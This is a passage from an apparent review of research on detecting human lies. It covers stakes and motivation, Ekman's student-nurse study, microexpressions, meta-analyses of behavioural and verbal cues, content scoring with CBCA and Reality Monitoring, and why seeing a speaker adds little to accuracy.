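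Burgoon and Floyd object to the early experiments for other reasons. Researchers usually compared a high-motivation group with a low-motivation group without checking that the groups differed in motivation. Some assumed that speakers would try harder with attractive listeners or with the opposite sex. When judges caught more lies, researchers also inferred that the liars' manner had suffered, without measuring it.

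For their own study, Burgoon and Floyd recruited 64 students, half of whom brought a friend while the rest talked to a stranger. Speakers told the truth on some topics and lied on others. They were asked about their goals, and both their conversation partners and trained coders rated their behaviour. Speakers who most wanted to preserve a good relationship, or who most closely watched their own and their partner's behaviour, mostly came across better, whether they were lying or telling the truth. Their partners trusted them more and judged them less accurately.

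Speakers who were mainly concerned with staying calm did come across as less pleasant. Their partners caught more of their lies but also doubted more of their true statements, which again suggests that the partners were more suspicious rather than better at detecting lies. The study is far from decisive, because Burgoon and Floyd tested a large number of correlations in a small sample and most were weak or not significant. But it does not support the idea that caring about success generally makes liars come across worse.

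### Are the lies in experiments too trivial?

Those who defend watching behaviour reply that students in a laboratory, even motivated ones, have little to fear. Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues (1991) argue in *Face, voice, and body in detecting deceit* that behaviour gives lies away mostly through emotion. A liar may hide an emotion, fear getting caught, feel guilty or enjoy fooling someone. None of these is likely when a student tells a stranger a harmless lie on a researcher's instructions, so a judge should have little to see.

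Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, make the same objection to the best-known evidence against behaviour, a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues. That study pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between lies and truths. Matsumoto and Wilson say that most of the lies had no consequences, and that hardly any speakers had to convince someone whose verdict mattered. They quote Frank and Svetieva, who note that in the same meta-analysis nervousness and a higher voice were better signs of lying when speakers were motivated. If mild incentives strengthen these cues, the risk of prison might strengthen them much more.

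Vrij and Fisher answer that higher stakes make honest people nervous too, since an innocent suspect may be terrified of not being believed. Higher stakes can therefore make both liars and truth-tellers more anxious without increasing the difference that a judge relies on to tell them apart. Vrij and Fisher cite an analysis of police interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson. The suspects looked away about as often when they lied as when they told the truth, and they moved less when they lied. Police officers who watched some of the recordings thought the suspects looked more nervous when telling the truth.

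Vrij and Fisher also describe two experiments in which some passengers smuggled an object on a ferry crossing. The smugglers said afterwards that they had felt much more nervous than the other passengers, which fits leakage theory's assumption that lying changes how people feel. But observers thought the smugglers seemed no more nervous than the others in the first experiment, and less nervous in the second. Observers in the second experiment were 39.2% accurate, which is worse than chance.

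Other evidence on serious lies is similar. Judges gained no advantage from video of the televised appeals described earlier, in which half the speakers had killed the relative they were asking for. Bond and DePaulo say that detection rates for high-stakes lies stay within a few percentage points of 50%. By their account, researchers who dislike the poor results find some fault in earlier methods, correct it, run a new study and announce that only theirs is valid. Accuracy sometimes rises a little, but never enough to be of much practical use.

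The objection is still a reasonable criticism of many experiments. Researchers can rarely establish the truth about serious lies, so they have few cases to study, and perhaps some kinds of serious lie are easier to spot than others. But people who defend watching a speaker's behaviour need to show that liars and truth-tellers become easier to tell apart as the stakes rise, and so far most studies that could show this have not.

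Ekman later doubted part of the original theory. In 1991 he and his colleagues suggested that it might apply only to moderately motivated liars. They wrote that when the stakes are extreme, people will control nearly everything they can, including most body movements, obvious facial expressions and their words. Only the pitch of the voice and subtle facial movements would escape control. If so, an ordinary observer would see the fewest signs of deception in the most serious lies.

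### The study that classified people with 86% accuracy

The 1991 study by Ekman and colleagues often sounds like the strongest evidence for watching behaviour. They showed 31 student nurses two films while an interviewer who could not see the screen asked about their feelings. The first film was pleasant, and the nurses described their reactions honestly. The second showed amputations and burns, and the nurses had to convince the interviewer that it was pleasant too. The stakes were higher than usual because the dean of the nursing school had invited the nurses to take part, and they believed that hiding distress would matter in their careers.

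The researchers measured faces and voices instead of asking people to guess who was lying. A trained scorer broke each facial expression into separate muscle movements, and a computer measured vocal pitch. One measure was the enjoyment smile, which involves the muscle around the eye as well as the one that pulls up the corner of the mouth. Another was the masking smile, in which traces of a negative emotion show through. Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan (1988) had argued that earlier studies missed such differences because they treated all smiles alike.

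For each nurse, the researchers compared the two interviews for the expected differences: more enjoyment smiles, fewer masking smiles and a lower vocal pitch in the honest one. They left a nurse unclassified if the difference was too small or if two measures gave conflicting results.

| Measure | Right | Wrong | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment smiles | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| Masking smiles | 11 | 4 | 16 |
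| Both kinds of smile | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Hand gestures accompanying speech | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Pitch | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Both kinds of smile and pitch | 19 | 3 | 9 |

The 86% figure comes from the last row, where the researchers classified 22 nurses and got 19 right. Those 19 are 61% of all 31 nurses. Using pitch alone, which requires no watching, they classified 18 nurses correctly. Adding smiles gave only one more correct classification but removed two errors.

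Even the 61% is hard to compare with human accuracy. The researchers compared an honest and a deceptive interview with the same person, while a judge in a typical experiment assesses a single statement from a stranger. The nurses' average pitch rose from about 221 to 228 hertz when they lied, but their normal pitch varied much more than that from nurse to nurse. Someone hearing a nurse for the first time would not know whether 228 hertz was high for her.

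The classification also relied on patterns that Ekman's team had already found in the same nurses. The 1988 study of smiles used this group, and an earlier study of pitch used 15 of them. The researchers left out other measures, such as hesitations, because these had not separated the honest interviews from the deceptive ones. A rule chosen because it fits one group will usually do worse on the next, so the researchers needed to test theirs on new people.

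The study also cannot show that lying caused the signs. All the nurses were watching a gruesome film when they lied and a pleasant one when they told the truth. Their smiles and voices might have changed in the same way if they had honestly described how upset they were. The honest interview always came first, because in pilot work the distress from the gruesome film had lasted into the next interview. Ekman and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against using the measures to decide who is lying, even if other researchers replicate the results. They suggest treating changes in face and voice as a reason to ask more questions.

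They also say that most observers do little or no better than chance without such measurements, but report finding a few people who were right 80% to 90% of the time. Bond and DePaulo doubt that such scores reflect unusual skill, because they tend to come from short tests, where luck affects the score more.

### Combinations of behaviours and brief expressions

The nurses study illustrates Matsumoto and Wilson's other main argument, that researchers should look at several behaviours together. One liar may speak in a higher voice while another smiles unconvincingly, so each cue can look weak on average even if most liars show at least one. The 2003 meta-analysis examined each cue separately, so it could not detect this pattern. Matsumoto and Wilson cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which combinations of cues identified lies with nearly 68% accuracy.

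This is a good reason to study combinations, but the 68% comes from statistical formulas applied to coded behaviour, not from people watching a speaker. A formula with many cues and few speakers can also fit chance patterns in the sample. With seven measurements for each of thirty people, some weighted mixture of the seven will separate the liars from the rest fairly well even if none of the measurements is related to lying. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge this risk. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, say researchers must not compare the accuracy of such formulas with that of human judges, especially when nobody has tested the formula on new cases.

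Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis is also a problem for the argument about stakes. Matsumoto and Wilson mention in a footnote that it found no effect of the kinds of context that concern them. They can fairly cite it as evidence for combinations of cues, but they need other evidence that serious lies are easier to detect.

There is more specific evidence for microexpressions. In the first studies, researchers looked for expressions lasting no more than 0.04 seconds, found very few, and got unclear results. Matsumoto and Hwang then tried longer limits in a 2018 experiment with short checkpoint interviews, in which some people were hiding a harmful intention. Expressions shorter than 0.2 seconds were still very rare. But when the researchers counted negative expressions lasting up to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, liars showed more of them than truth-tellers. Liars also showed more of them on questions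 they had to lie about than on questions they could answer honestly, while truth-tellers showed no such increase between the two sets of questions. Because this compares each person with themselves, a generally anxious person would not look like a liar just for being anxious.

These expressions may not have been microexpressions. Matsumoto and Hwang set the upper limit at half a second because earlier work had timed ordinary expressions at between 0.67 and 4 seconds. But Ekman and Friesen wrote in 1969 that ordinary facial expressions often last about half a second, and Vrij and Fisher give Ekman's range for microexpressions as a twenty-fifth to a fifth of a second. The experiment may have found that liars show brief but ordinary negative expressions more often, which would be useful to know but would not confirm the theory that hidden emotions leak out in very fast expressions. Vrij and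 Fisher see no evidence that microexpressions distinguish liars from truth-tellers, or that learning to spot them improves lie detection.

Some of the researchers who support watching behaviour have a commercial interest in the answer. Matsumoto and Wilson declare that they work for Humintell, which does research and training on behavioural signs of deception, and Matsumoto is its director. His article for SPSP recommends that people who want to detect lies learn to read microexpressions. The findings may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want other teams to repeat them.

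### Do people detect lies without knowing it?

Another defence is that people's verdicts, though poor, understate what they know. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue from evolution that a species whose members deceive one another should develop some ability to detect it. But openly distrusting others harms people socially. They suggest that information about a lie reaches awareness, and affects what people say about it, only when missing the lie would do them more harm than showing distrust. In most experiments a judge loses nothing by believing a liar, so this account predicts poor verdicts.

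To test such ideas, researchers need a measure that does not depend on asking who lied. In one experiment, ten Brinke and colleagues showed 72 people videos of liars and truth-tellers, then timed their responses to the speakers' faces in a word-sorting task. Differences in speed might show that people associate a liar's face with dishonesty even if they called the speaker honest. Other researchers give judges a distracting task before they decide, on the theory that unconscious thought can weigh many small signs at once and is less likely to rely on stereotypes.

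Sporer and Ulatowska distinguish this work from indirect lie detection, in which judges consciously answer a different question. A researcher may ask whether the speaker seems to be thinking hard, or whether the judge feels comfortable watching, instead of whether the speaker is lying. If the answers differ between lies and truths, they may contain information that the judges' verdicts do not. This need not involve any unconscious process, since the question may simply turn judges' attention from the speaker's gaze to a more useful sign.

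Sporer and Ulatowska are sympathetic to indirect methods but consider the evidence for unconscious detection scarce and equivocal. Almost none of the experiments with distracting tasks include independent evidence that an unconscious process took place. Many of the studies also use only eight or ten statements, so the peculiarities of a few speakers could decide the result. Sporer and Ulatowska acknowledge that some replications may have failed. Other critics go further. Levine doubts that either approach is better than asking directly, and Street and Vadillo see unconscious lie detection as part of a wider failure to replicate findings about unconscious influences.

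A reliable average difference may also be of little use for judging individual speakers. Suppose that judges rate liars as thinking hard at 4.2 on a seven-point scale and truth-tellers at 4.0. With enough judges, this difference could be statistically significant. But if ratings commonly vary by a point or more between speakers, a rating of 4.2 is very weak evidence that a particular speaker lied. Sporer and Ulatowska recommend also having judges use their ratings to classify each statement, so that researchers can see whether accuracy improves.

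Most of these studies used video with sound, so even a successful result would not show that judges had relied on the speaker's face or body. They could have noticed a thin or implausible story without being able to say what was wrong with it. Sporer and Ulatowska expect indirect questions to work best when they concern the content of a statement.

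## How much do lies differ from truths in behaviour and in words?

Judges might do poorly because they miss good cues, or because few good cues exist. To separate these possibilities, researchers can test the cues without judges. They record people lying and telling the truth, measure something in each recording, such as hand movements or the number of details, and compare the averages for lies and truths.

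### The 2003 meta-analysis of cues

The 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which Matsumoto and Wilson criticise, pooled comparisons of lies and truths covering 158 cues in 120 independent samples of speakers. Most cues had little or no link to lying, and the median effect size, ignoring direction, was about 0.10.

The bell-curve model of judges' impressions also works for a cue. Suppose half the statements are lies, and someone measures the cue perfectly and draws the line between "lie" and "truth" in the best possible place. That person classifies about 52% of statements correctly if the cue's d is 0.10, 56% if it is 0.30, and 61% if it is 0.55.

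The table lists the 14 cues that differed significantly between lies and truths and were based on at least six estimates. It also includes eye contact and smiling, which many people expect to matter. A positive d means that liars showed more of the cue.

| Cue | d | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible behaviour** | | |
| Fidgeting | 0.16 | 14 |
| Hand gestures that illustrate speech | −0.14 | 16 |
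| Pleasant facial expression | −0.12 | 13 |
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 32 |
| Smiling | 0.00 | 27 |
| **Voice** | | |
| Tense voice | 0.26 | 10 |
| High pitch | 0.21 | 12 |
| **Words** | | |
| Details | −0.30 | 24 |
| Logical structure | −0.25 | 6 |
| Plausibility | −0.23 | 9 |
| Negative statements and complaints | 0.21 | 9 |
| **Mixed** | | |
| Immediacy (direct, personal answers) | −0.55 | 7 |
| Discrepant or ambivalent manner | 0.34 | 7 |
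| Uncertainty in words and voice | 0.30 | 10 |
| Nervousness overall | 0.27 | 16 |
| Involvement in words and voice | −0.21 | 7 |

Liars' accounts tend to be less detailed and less coherent than truth-tellers', and liars tend to sound more tense and evasive. Liars also less often corrected themselves spontaneously (d = −0.29) or admitted that they had forgotten something (−0.42), though each finding rests on only five estimates. Most participants in the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues believed that liars correct themselves more often.

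These are averages over many speakers. As with the student nurses, a high voice is weak evidence that a particular person is lying.

The averages also hide how much motivation affects some cues. In the figures that Matsumoto and Wilson quote, the effect for pitch was 0.59 when speakers were motivated and statistically zero when they were not. The effect for nervousness was 0.35 when speakers were motivated. The pitch effect is large by the standards of this research, but a judge has to hear the speaker to use it.

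The 2003 meta-analysis is least informative about the face. Matsumoto and Wilson list the facial measures it used, including raised brows, stretched lips and undifferentiated smiling, and object that these are ambiguous or unrelated to recognised expressions of emotion. At the time, no published experiment had tested microexpressions. The results therefore count against only the facial signs that researchers measured, and finer measurement might find better ones.

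### Which cues count as nonverbal?

Researchers usually call everything except the words nonverbal, so the term covers the voice as well as visible behaviour. Comparisons between "verbal" and "nonverbal" cues depend heavily on this choice and on how researchers treat the cues in the table's last group.

In *Reading Lies*, Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag concentrate on the 50 cues with at least six estimates. In the preprint of their review, nine of the 14 significant cues have a nonverbal element, with an average d of 0.25, and eight have a verbal element, with an average d of 0.30. Matsumoto and Wilson quote the published version, which gives ten cues with a nonverbal element and an average d of 0.26.

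The figure of 10 out of 14 counts against the view that words reveal lies better than other cues do, but Vrij and colleagues put more weight on the cues that failed to distinguish lies from truths. In the preprint's count, 26 of the 35 nonverbal cues (74%) had no relationship with lying, compared with 10 of the 18 verbal ones (56%). They conclude that nonverbal cues are faint and unreliable and that verbal cues are more promising.

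The 35 nonverbal and 18 verbal cues add up to 53, so three of the 50 cues were counted in both groups. The significant cues, nine nonverbal and eight verbal, also add up to three more than the actual total of 14, so all three double-counted cues were significant. They are almost certainly immediacy, uncertainty and involvement, which raters assessed from the words and the voice together. Without them, 6 of 32 nonverbal cues (19%) and 5 of 15 verbal cues (33%) were significant. The verbal share is still higher, but with so few cues, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

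The cue that was reclassified between the preprint and the published review seems to be the discrepant or ambivalent manner, since moving it between the behavioural and verbal groups reproduces both averages. Either label is defensible, because a speaker can seem ambivalent by contradicting an earlier sentence or by smiling while describing something sad.

Among the significant cues in the table, the visible nonverbal cues are weaker than the vocal ones. The three purely visible cues have an average d of 0.14, the two vocal cues about 0.24, and the four cues that depend on words alone about 0.25. These averages overstate how well cues work in general, because they leave out the cues that weren't significant. Still, the voice accounts for much of the nonverbal cues' average effect, and a judge watching silent video loses the voice as well as the words. That fits the finding that judges do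 worst without sound and about equally well in every other channel.

### Visible behaviours in more detail

In 2007 Sporer and Schwandt published a meta-analysis of about a dozen visible behaviours. They wanted to know whether differences between the experiments, such as how motivated the speakers were or how long they had to prepare, could explain why results for the same behaviour varied so much. Overall, only three behaviours were reliably linked to lying. Liars nodded less, moved their hands less, and moved their feet and legs less. All three links were weak, with hand movements showing the strongest.

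So the typical liar moves, if anything, slightly less than the typical truth-teller, contrary to popular belief. This agrees with the police interviews described earlier, in which suspects in serious crimes moved less when they lied. The positive figure for fidgeting in the 2003 table need not contradict this. Fidgeting means scratching, rubbing or playing with an object, while a count of hand movements can include the gestures that accompany speech, which liars make less often. A researcher who counts all movement and one who counts only fidgeting can therefore get opposite results from the same recording.

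Sporer and Schwandt found no reliable difference in gaze between liars and truth-tellers. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the effect for eye contact was near zero, based on 32 estimates, more than for almost any other cue. These results contradict the most widely held belief about liars, that they avoid eye contact.

### Scoring the content of a statement

Research on verbal content has mostly relied on two scoring schemes, which look for signs of truth more than for signs of lying.

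Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) grew out of German psychologists' assessments of children's testimony about sexual abuse. It is based on Udo Undeutsch's hypothesis that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. A trained coder checks a transcript for 19 criteria. Three concern the statement as a whole, such as its logical structure and the amount of detail. Others concern specific content, such as reported conversation, unexpected complications and superfluous details. Another group covers things a liar would supposedly avoid for fear of looking bad, such as correcting oneself or admitting a lapse of memory. In research, coders often give each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points and add up the points. In legal practice, CBCA has no fixed passing score, and the psychologist must also consider the person's age and verbal ability and the quality of the interview.

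Reality Monitoring began as a theory of how people tell their own memories of real events from memories of things they only imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that real memories contain more sensory information, more about place and time, and more feeling, while imagined ones contain more traces of thinking, such as inferences about what must have happened. Deception researchers turned this into a list of criteria for judging other people's statements, on the assumption that a lie resembles an imagined memory.

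Consider someone reporting a theft:

> I got to the platform at about six. No, it was later than that, because the kiosk had already shut. A man with a soaking wet dog sat down next to me and asked if this was the Leeds train, and I said, "I hope so." I can't remember whether he got on. When I stood up, my bag was gone.

| Part of the statement | CBCA | Reality Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it was later than that" | Spontaneous correction | Information about time |
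| "because the kiosk had already shut" | Event tied to its surroundings | Inference, a sign of imagination |
| The soaking wet dog | Superfluous or unusual detail | Sensory information |
| The man sitting down and asking | Interaction | Information about place |
| "I hope so" | Reported conversation | Something heard |
| "I can't remember whether he got on" | Admitted lack of memory | No criterion |

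Had the speaker only stated that someone took a bag at the station that evening, a coder would have found almost nothing to score.

The two schemes mostly agree here but differ on the remark about the kiosk. Under CBCA, the remark suggests truth because it helps place the event in ordinary life. Under Reality Monitoring, working out the time from a closed kiosk counts as reasoning, which the theory predicts will be more common in accounts of imagined events.

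The statement about the missing bag is made up for illustration, and a liar who knows the criteria can invent one like it. A short, flat account may still be true if the speaker is tired, young or terse.

Vrij and colleagues offer two reasons to expect liars to give less detail. Inventing convincing details takes imagination, and every detail is a risk if the listener might know something that contradicts it. Truth-tellers often assume their honesty will be obvious, so they have less reason to be careful.

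In pooled results, content scoring separates lies from truths much better than any visible behaviour does. A 2016 meta-analysis by Oberlader and colleagues covered 55 studies with 3,399 participants and found an overall effect of 1.03, using a version of d that corrects for small samples. CBCA and Reality Monitoring did not differ significantly. On the bell-curve model, an effect of that size allows about 70% of statements to be classified correctly. Later meta-analyses found a d of about 0.55 for the total number of details alone, compared with the 0.30 from 2003. Part of the increase may be because content-scoring experiments tend to ask for a full account of an event, which leaves more room for details than a brief answer about an opinion or a feeling.

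However, comparing the 1.03 for the content score with the 0.16 for fidgeting would be unfair, because the content score adds up many criteria and fidgeting is a single cue. A fair comparison would use a set of verbal criteria and a set of visible behaviours.

The coders also have training, a transcript and time to reread it, all of which an ordinary judge lacks. Some studies also used a statistical formula to weight the criteria. Oberlader and colleagues found that these formulas separated true and invented statements better than simple totals did, though this advantage might shrink on new statements.

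### Are the published effects too large?

Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that many of the published figures may be greatly inflated. He examined data from research on cues and ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many imaginary experiments whose true effects the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher can then compare the effects that a published literature would report with the true ones.

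Suppose liars show slightly more of some cue, with a d of 0.10, and a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, each of whom makes one statement. With so few people, chance typically moves the estimate up or down by about 0.3. To be statistically significant, the estimate must reach about 0.64 in either direction, more than six times the true effect. Only about one in 16 such experiments will produce an estimate that large, and nearly a fifth of those will be in the wrong direction, with liars appearing to show less of the cue.

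If journals publish mainly significant results, readers mostly see experiments that overestimated the difference by chance. Pooling these exaggerated estimates gives an exaggerated average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, an experiment comparing liars with truth-tellers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, and experiments on deception rarely have close to that many. For a d of 0.55, it would need about 53 in each group.

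Luke names three causes of inflated effect sizes: selective publication, experiments too small to detect realistic effects, and too few estimates per cue. Luke concludes from the simulations that nobody can tell from the existing literature whether any given effect is real or a false positive, and warns against relying on such cues in practice.

Bond, Levine and Hartwig noted in 2015 that the longer researchers have studied a cue, the smaller its pooled effect tends to be. This decline would be expected if a cue first attracts attention because of an unusually strong result, since later results would usually be weaker and lower the average. The 2003 table loosely fits this pattern. Immediacy has the largest effect but only seven estimates, while smiling and eye contact have about thirty each and effects of practically zero.

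As a precaution against overestimating the differences, DePaulo and colleagues entered a cue's effect as zero when it was reported only as not significant, without a figure. This would tend to make the averages too small, but it cannot make up for experiments that nobody reported.

Luke's argument applies to verbal cues as much as to visible ones, because selective publication can affect both. The 2003 meta-analysis has only six estimates for logical structure and nine for plausibility. The finding for number of details is less vulnerable, with 24 estimates there and many more since. The argument does little to support the visible cues that failed to separate lies from truths, because selective publication makes effects look larger, and the effect for eye contact is already about zero.

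Oberlader and colleagues responded to this kind of criticism in 2021. They extended their collection to 71 studies and tried several statistical corrections for research bias, after first testing each on data known to be biased. Only one correction performed well enough. With it, CBCA and Reality Monitoring still distinguished true accounts from invented ones, but results varied so much between studies that the team could say only that the effect was moderate to large. In the same analysis, they found no support for Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), which some police forces use on written statements.

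In the 2016 meta-analysis, unpublished studies of content scoring had larger effects than published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if journals had been rejecting studies with weak or null results. It therefore seems likely that verbal content does differ between truths and lies, though a figure like 1.03 is probably too precise to trust and may well be too high.

### What combining cues achieves

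Weak cues can distinguish lies from truths better in combination than individually. If ten independent cues each had a d of 0.26, the average for the ten significant nonverbal cues, the best combination of them would have a d of 0.26 × √10, or about 0.82, and would classify 66% of statements correctly. Ten independent cues with the median effect of 0.10 would classify about 56% correctly. Real cues overlap, since a speaker with a tense voice also tends to seem nervous, so combining ten of them would be less accurate than these calculations.

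Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, measured how well combinations of cues predict lying in practice. They found 125 documents, 33 unpublished, in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues. These covered 144 samples of speakers and 26,866 statements. The average analysis used about ten cues, and one used 255. The collection excludes machine learning, which the later section on software covers.

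In each sample, a formula weights the cues to best predict which statements were lies. The formula's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.52 on average. Hartwig and Bond explain that this figure is too high because the analyst chooses the weights already knowing which statements are lies. They estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements, which is equivalent to a d of 0.93, or 67.86% accuracy.

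Matsumoto and Wilson use this figure of nearly 68% to defend watching behaviour. It is well above the 54% of human judges, but the cues behind it were mostly verbal. On average, 48% of the cues in an analysis concerned the content of speech and 14% came from written statements. Only 20% were visible, 11% were vocal, and 7% were general impressions such as nervousness.

Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly, though, between samples in which researchers relied more on visible behaviour and those in which they relied more on words. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison of content scoring with visible behaviour, and it does not show that verbal cues predict lies better. The evidence is indirect, because the samples also differed in their speakers and lies. A stronger test would code the same statements for equal numbers of visible and verbal cues, then try the formula from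 each set on new speakers.

In the 114 samples that reported the figures, the strongest individual cue had an average correlation with lying of 0.43, against 0.52 for the full combination of cues. A correlation of 0.43 is equivalent to a d of about 0.95, far above anything in the 2003 table. The two results are compatible because the strongest cue can differ from sample to sample, and choosing it after seeing the results favours cues whose correlations were inflated by chance. With ten unrelated cues and 65 speakers, the largest of the ten correlations would typically be around 0.24 by chance alone.

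Accuracy did not depend on the stakes either. The correlation averaged 0.55 in the 16 samples with highly motivated speakers, most of whom were covering up a crime, 0.48 with moderately motivated speakers, and 0.54 with speakers who had no special motivation. Strong emotion made no significant difference (0.55 with it, 0.51 without). Like Vrij and Fisher, Hartwig and Bond suggest that a tense situation affects honest speakers as much as liars. However, they had few samples with highly motivated speakers and did not examine whether serious lies come with different cues from trivial ones.

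Accuracy was about the same in published and unpublished studies, and in studies with few and many speakers, so small or selectively published studies do not seem to account for the overall result. This is some evidence against Luke's worry for combinations of cues, though it cannot show which individual cues are real.

A human judge could not simply apply these formulas. Hartwig and Bond point out that building one requires many statements made under similar conditions and knowledge of which were lies. A judge who meets a stranger has neither the statements nor that knowledge. The next section covers whether judges at least pay attention to the right cues.

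### Where researchers agree

Fifty researchers who had published empirical work on cues to deception within the previous 15 years answered a survey about such cues. On average, they had written about 17 publications on deception. For each of eight common cues, they stated whether liars show it more often than truth-tellers, less often, or about equally often. An answer counted as a consensus if at least 80% chose it.

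The only answer that passed, with more than 80% choosing it, was that liars and truth-tellers do not differ in how much they avert their gaze. About 70% each said that the two do not differ in nervous behaviour and that liars give fewer details. For body movement, consistency, fluency, the delay before answering and whether a statement makes sense, the most popular answer got around half the votes or fewer.

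The low response rate does not explain the disagreement. Even if the 72 of 122 invited researchers who did not take part had all chosen the most popular answer for each cue, agreement would have been below 80% on four of those five cues and exactly 80% on the fifth.

The experts also disagreed about when cues become stronger. They were surveyed on whether each cue depends on mental effort, motivation, stakes and preparation, and they reached no consensus on any of the 32 combinations of cue and factor. Wherever at least half of them agreed, they agreed that the factor has no effect on the cue.

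The experts gave somewhat clearer answers about explanations. Almost 75% said that microexpressions have little or no scientific support as an explanation of cues to deception, the worst result among the eight explanations in the survey. The idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth did best, and only two respondents said it had little or no support. When asked to name other useful cues, the experts came up with ten. Three of the fifty experts named verifiable details, and no more than two named any of the other cues.

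## Why does seeing the speaker add so little?

Judges do about as well as chance with silent video, and adding video to audio barely improves their accuracy. Judges may expect liars to look a way that very few do. Seeing the speaker may also distract them from the words, or visible behaviour may contain very little information about lying. These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

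### The stereotype of the tormented liar

Bond and DePaulo explain their results with what they call a double standard. People are practical about their own lies. They exaggerate, leave things out or give a misleading answer to get through an awkward moment, and they seldom feel guilty or even think of it as lying. But they judge other people's lies as moral failings. When college students rated 555 words for personality traits, they rated being a liar the least desirable. People therefore assume that lying torments the liar, and expect liars to fidget, look away and struggle to speak.

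According to this theory, judges compare each speaker with that picture. Most liars are not tormented, so judges believe them. Someone who is terrified of not being believed fits the picture even when telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo therefore predict that fear of disbelief, rather than lying, makes people look dishonest. Because the picture is mostly visual, it should influence judges most on silent video, when they have little other evidence.

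The comparison of motivated and unmotivated speakers described earlier fits this prediction, since motivated speakers looked less honest on silent video but did not sound less honest. However, in experiments that varied motivation, it made lies slightly easier to tell from truths, which should not happen if the theory is right that only the fear matters.

Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment that tests the stereotype more directly. A mock police officer fidgeted with his fingers while interviewing half of the suspects and kept still with the others. Both innocent and guilty suspects fidgeted more when the officer did, presumably because people unconsciously copy one another. Observers who watched the recordings found these suspects more deceptive, even though the officer had caused the extra fidgeting and it was therefore not a sign of guilt.

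The stereotype has a limited influence. In the 2006 averages, judges called 52.2% of statements on silent video true, so their truth bias became weaker without reversing. It reversed only for motivated speakers, although Vrij and colleagues write in their review that judges who have only visual cues develop a lie bias, a tendency to judge people as liars. The preprint of the same review also reports the wrong figures for accuracy. Its 52% for silent video, 63% for audio and 56% for both are Bond and DePaulo's adjusted percentages of statements that judges called true. Treating them as accuracy makes sound look far more useful than it is.

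Greater suspicion does not explain lower accuracy either, because suspicious judges catch more lies but also doubt more truths. The stereotype would make judges less accurate only if it also led them to rely on useless signs when better ones were available. If a silent video contains no useful signs, even a judge with correct beliefs about how liars behave would do no better than anyone else. The stereotype is therefore a good explanation of why people look less honest than they sound, but a less complete explanation of why judges cannot tell lies from truths by watching.

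Bond and DePaulo explain truth bias as a reluctance to call anyone a liar. This reluctance should be strongest toward people the judge has some connection to. In five studies, people did believe a speaker more when they were talking to that person than when they were only observing (d = 0.26). But this has little to do with the difference between channels.

Vrij and colleagues offer several reasons why the stereotype survives. In one experiment, people told the truth in one interview and lied in another, then described how they had behaved. They wrongly believed they had looked away and moved more while lying. People monitor themselves for anything suspicious when they lie, so they notice each glance away, but they overlook the same glances when they tell the truth. In another experiment, observers who were told someone was lying overestimated how much that person looked away. And people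 often discover a lie long after hearing it, when they have probably forgotten how the liar behaved.

### Does the picture distract judges from the words?

The distraction hypothesis comes from Maier and Thurber's 1968 study, in which listeners and readers did much better than people who could also watch the speaker. A judge who is studying a speaker's hands may miss a contradiction in the story. This is a stronger claim than saying that visible behaviour is uninformative, because judges could ignore uninformative behaviour, while a distraction should make them less accurate.

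In *Explanations for Visual Cue Primacy in Judgments of Honesty and Deceit*, Stiff, Miller and colleagues (1989) tested the hypothesis by asking undergraduates to rate the truthfulness of an actress playing a college student in a videotaped interview. The undergraduates relied on her nonverbal behaviour, as the hypothesis predicts, but they still processed what she said, which contradicts its central claim. Because the speaker was acting, the study can show what influences judges but not how accurate they are.

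In a second study, Stiff and colleagues found support for a different explanation, which they call situational familiarity. Verbal content was the main influence on judgements when the situation was familiar, but nonverbal behaviour also mattered when it was unfamiliar. Under this explanation, unlike distraction, judges take in the words either way but cannot always assess them. A nurse who hears a colleague describe a night shift can tell whether the events make sense. Someone who has never worked in a hospital has no experience to judge the account against, and may look to the speaker's manner instead.

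*Listening, not watching* (2011) reports four experiments that extend this idea to accuracy. Judges who were familiar with the situation were better at recognising both truths and lies. Statistical analyses linked their advantage to greater use of verbal content and less use of nonverbal cues, but something else about familiarity could have both improved their accuracy and changed which cues they used. In *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013) manipulated how familiar the situation seemed to judges and found that accuracy was 21% greater when it seemed familiar. That is a very large gain for this field, so it needs replication with many speakers before anyone relies on it.

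The strongest evidence against distraction is that judges are about equally accurate with audio alone and with video that has sound. If the picture distracted people much, judges with audio alone should do better, but in the 47 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, they did very slightly worse. Bogaard and colleagues predicted that video would reduce accuracy and found no significant effect, though they note that their clips may have been too short for visible behaviour to distract judges much.

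Equal accuracy does not fully rule out distraction. The picture might draw some of the judges' attention away from the words but also give them useful visible cues, leaving their accuracy unchanged. Researchers could separate these effects by testing how much of the statement judges remember with and without the picture. But distraction cannot explain why judges do so badly with silent video, because there are no words to distract them from.

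### Separating bad judgement from bad evidence

Judges might fail because they use evidence badly or because the evidence is poor. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined which matters more using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A judge has to infer lying from cues, much as a doctor has to infer cancer from symptoms that are each only loosely related to the disease.

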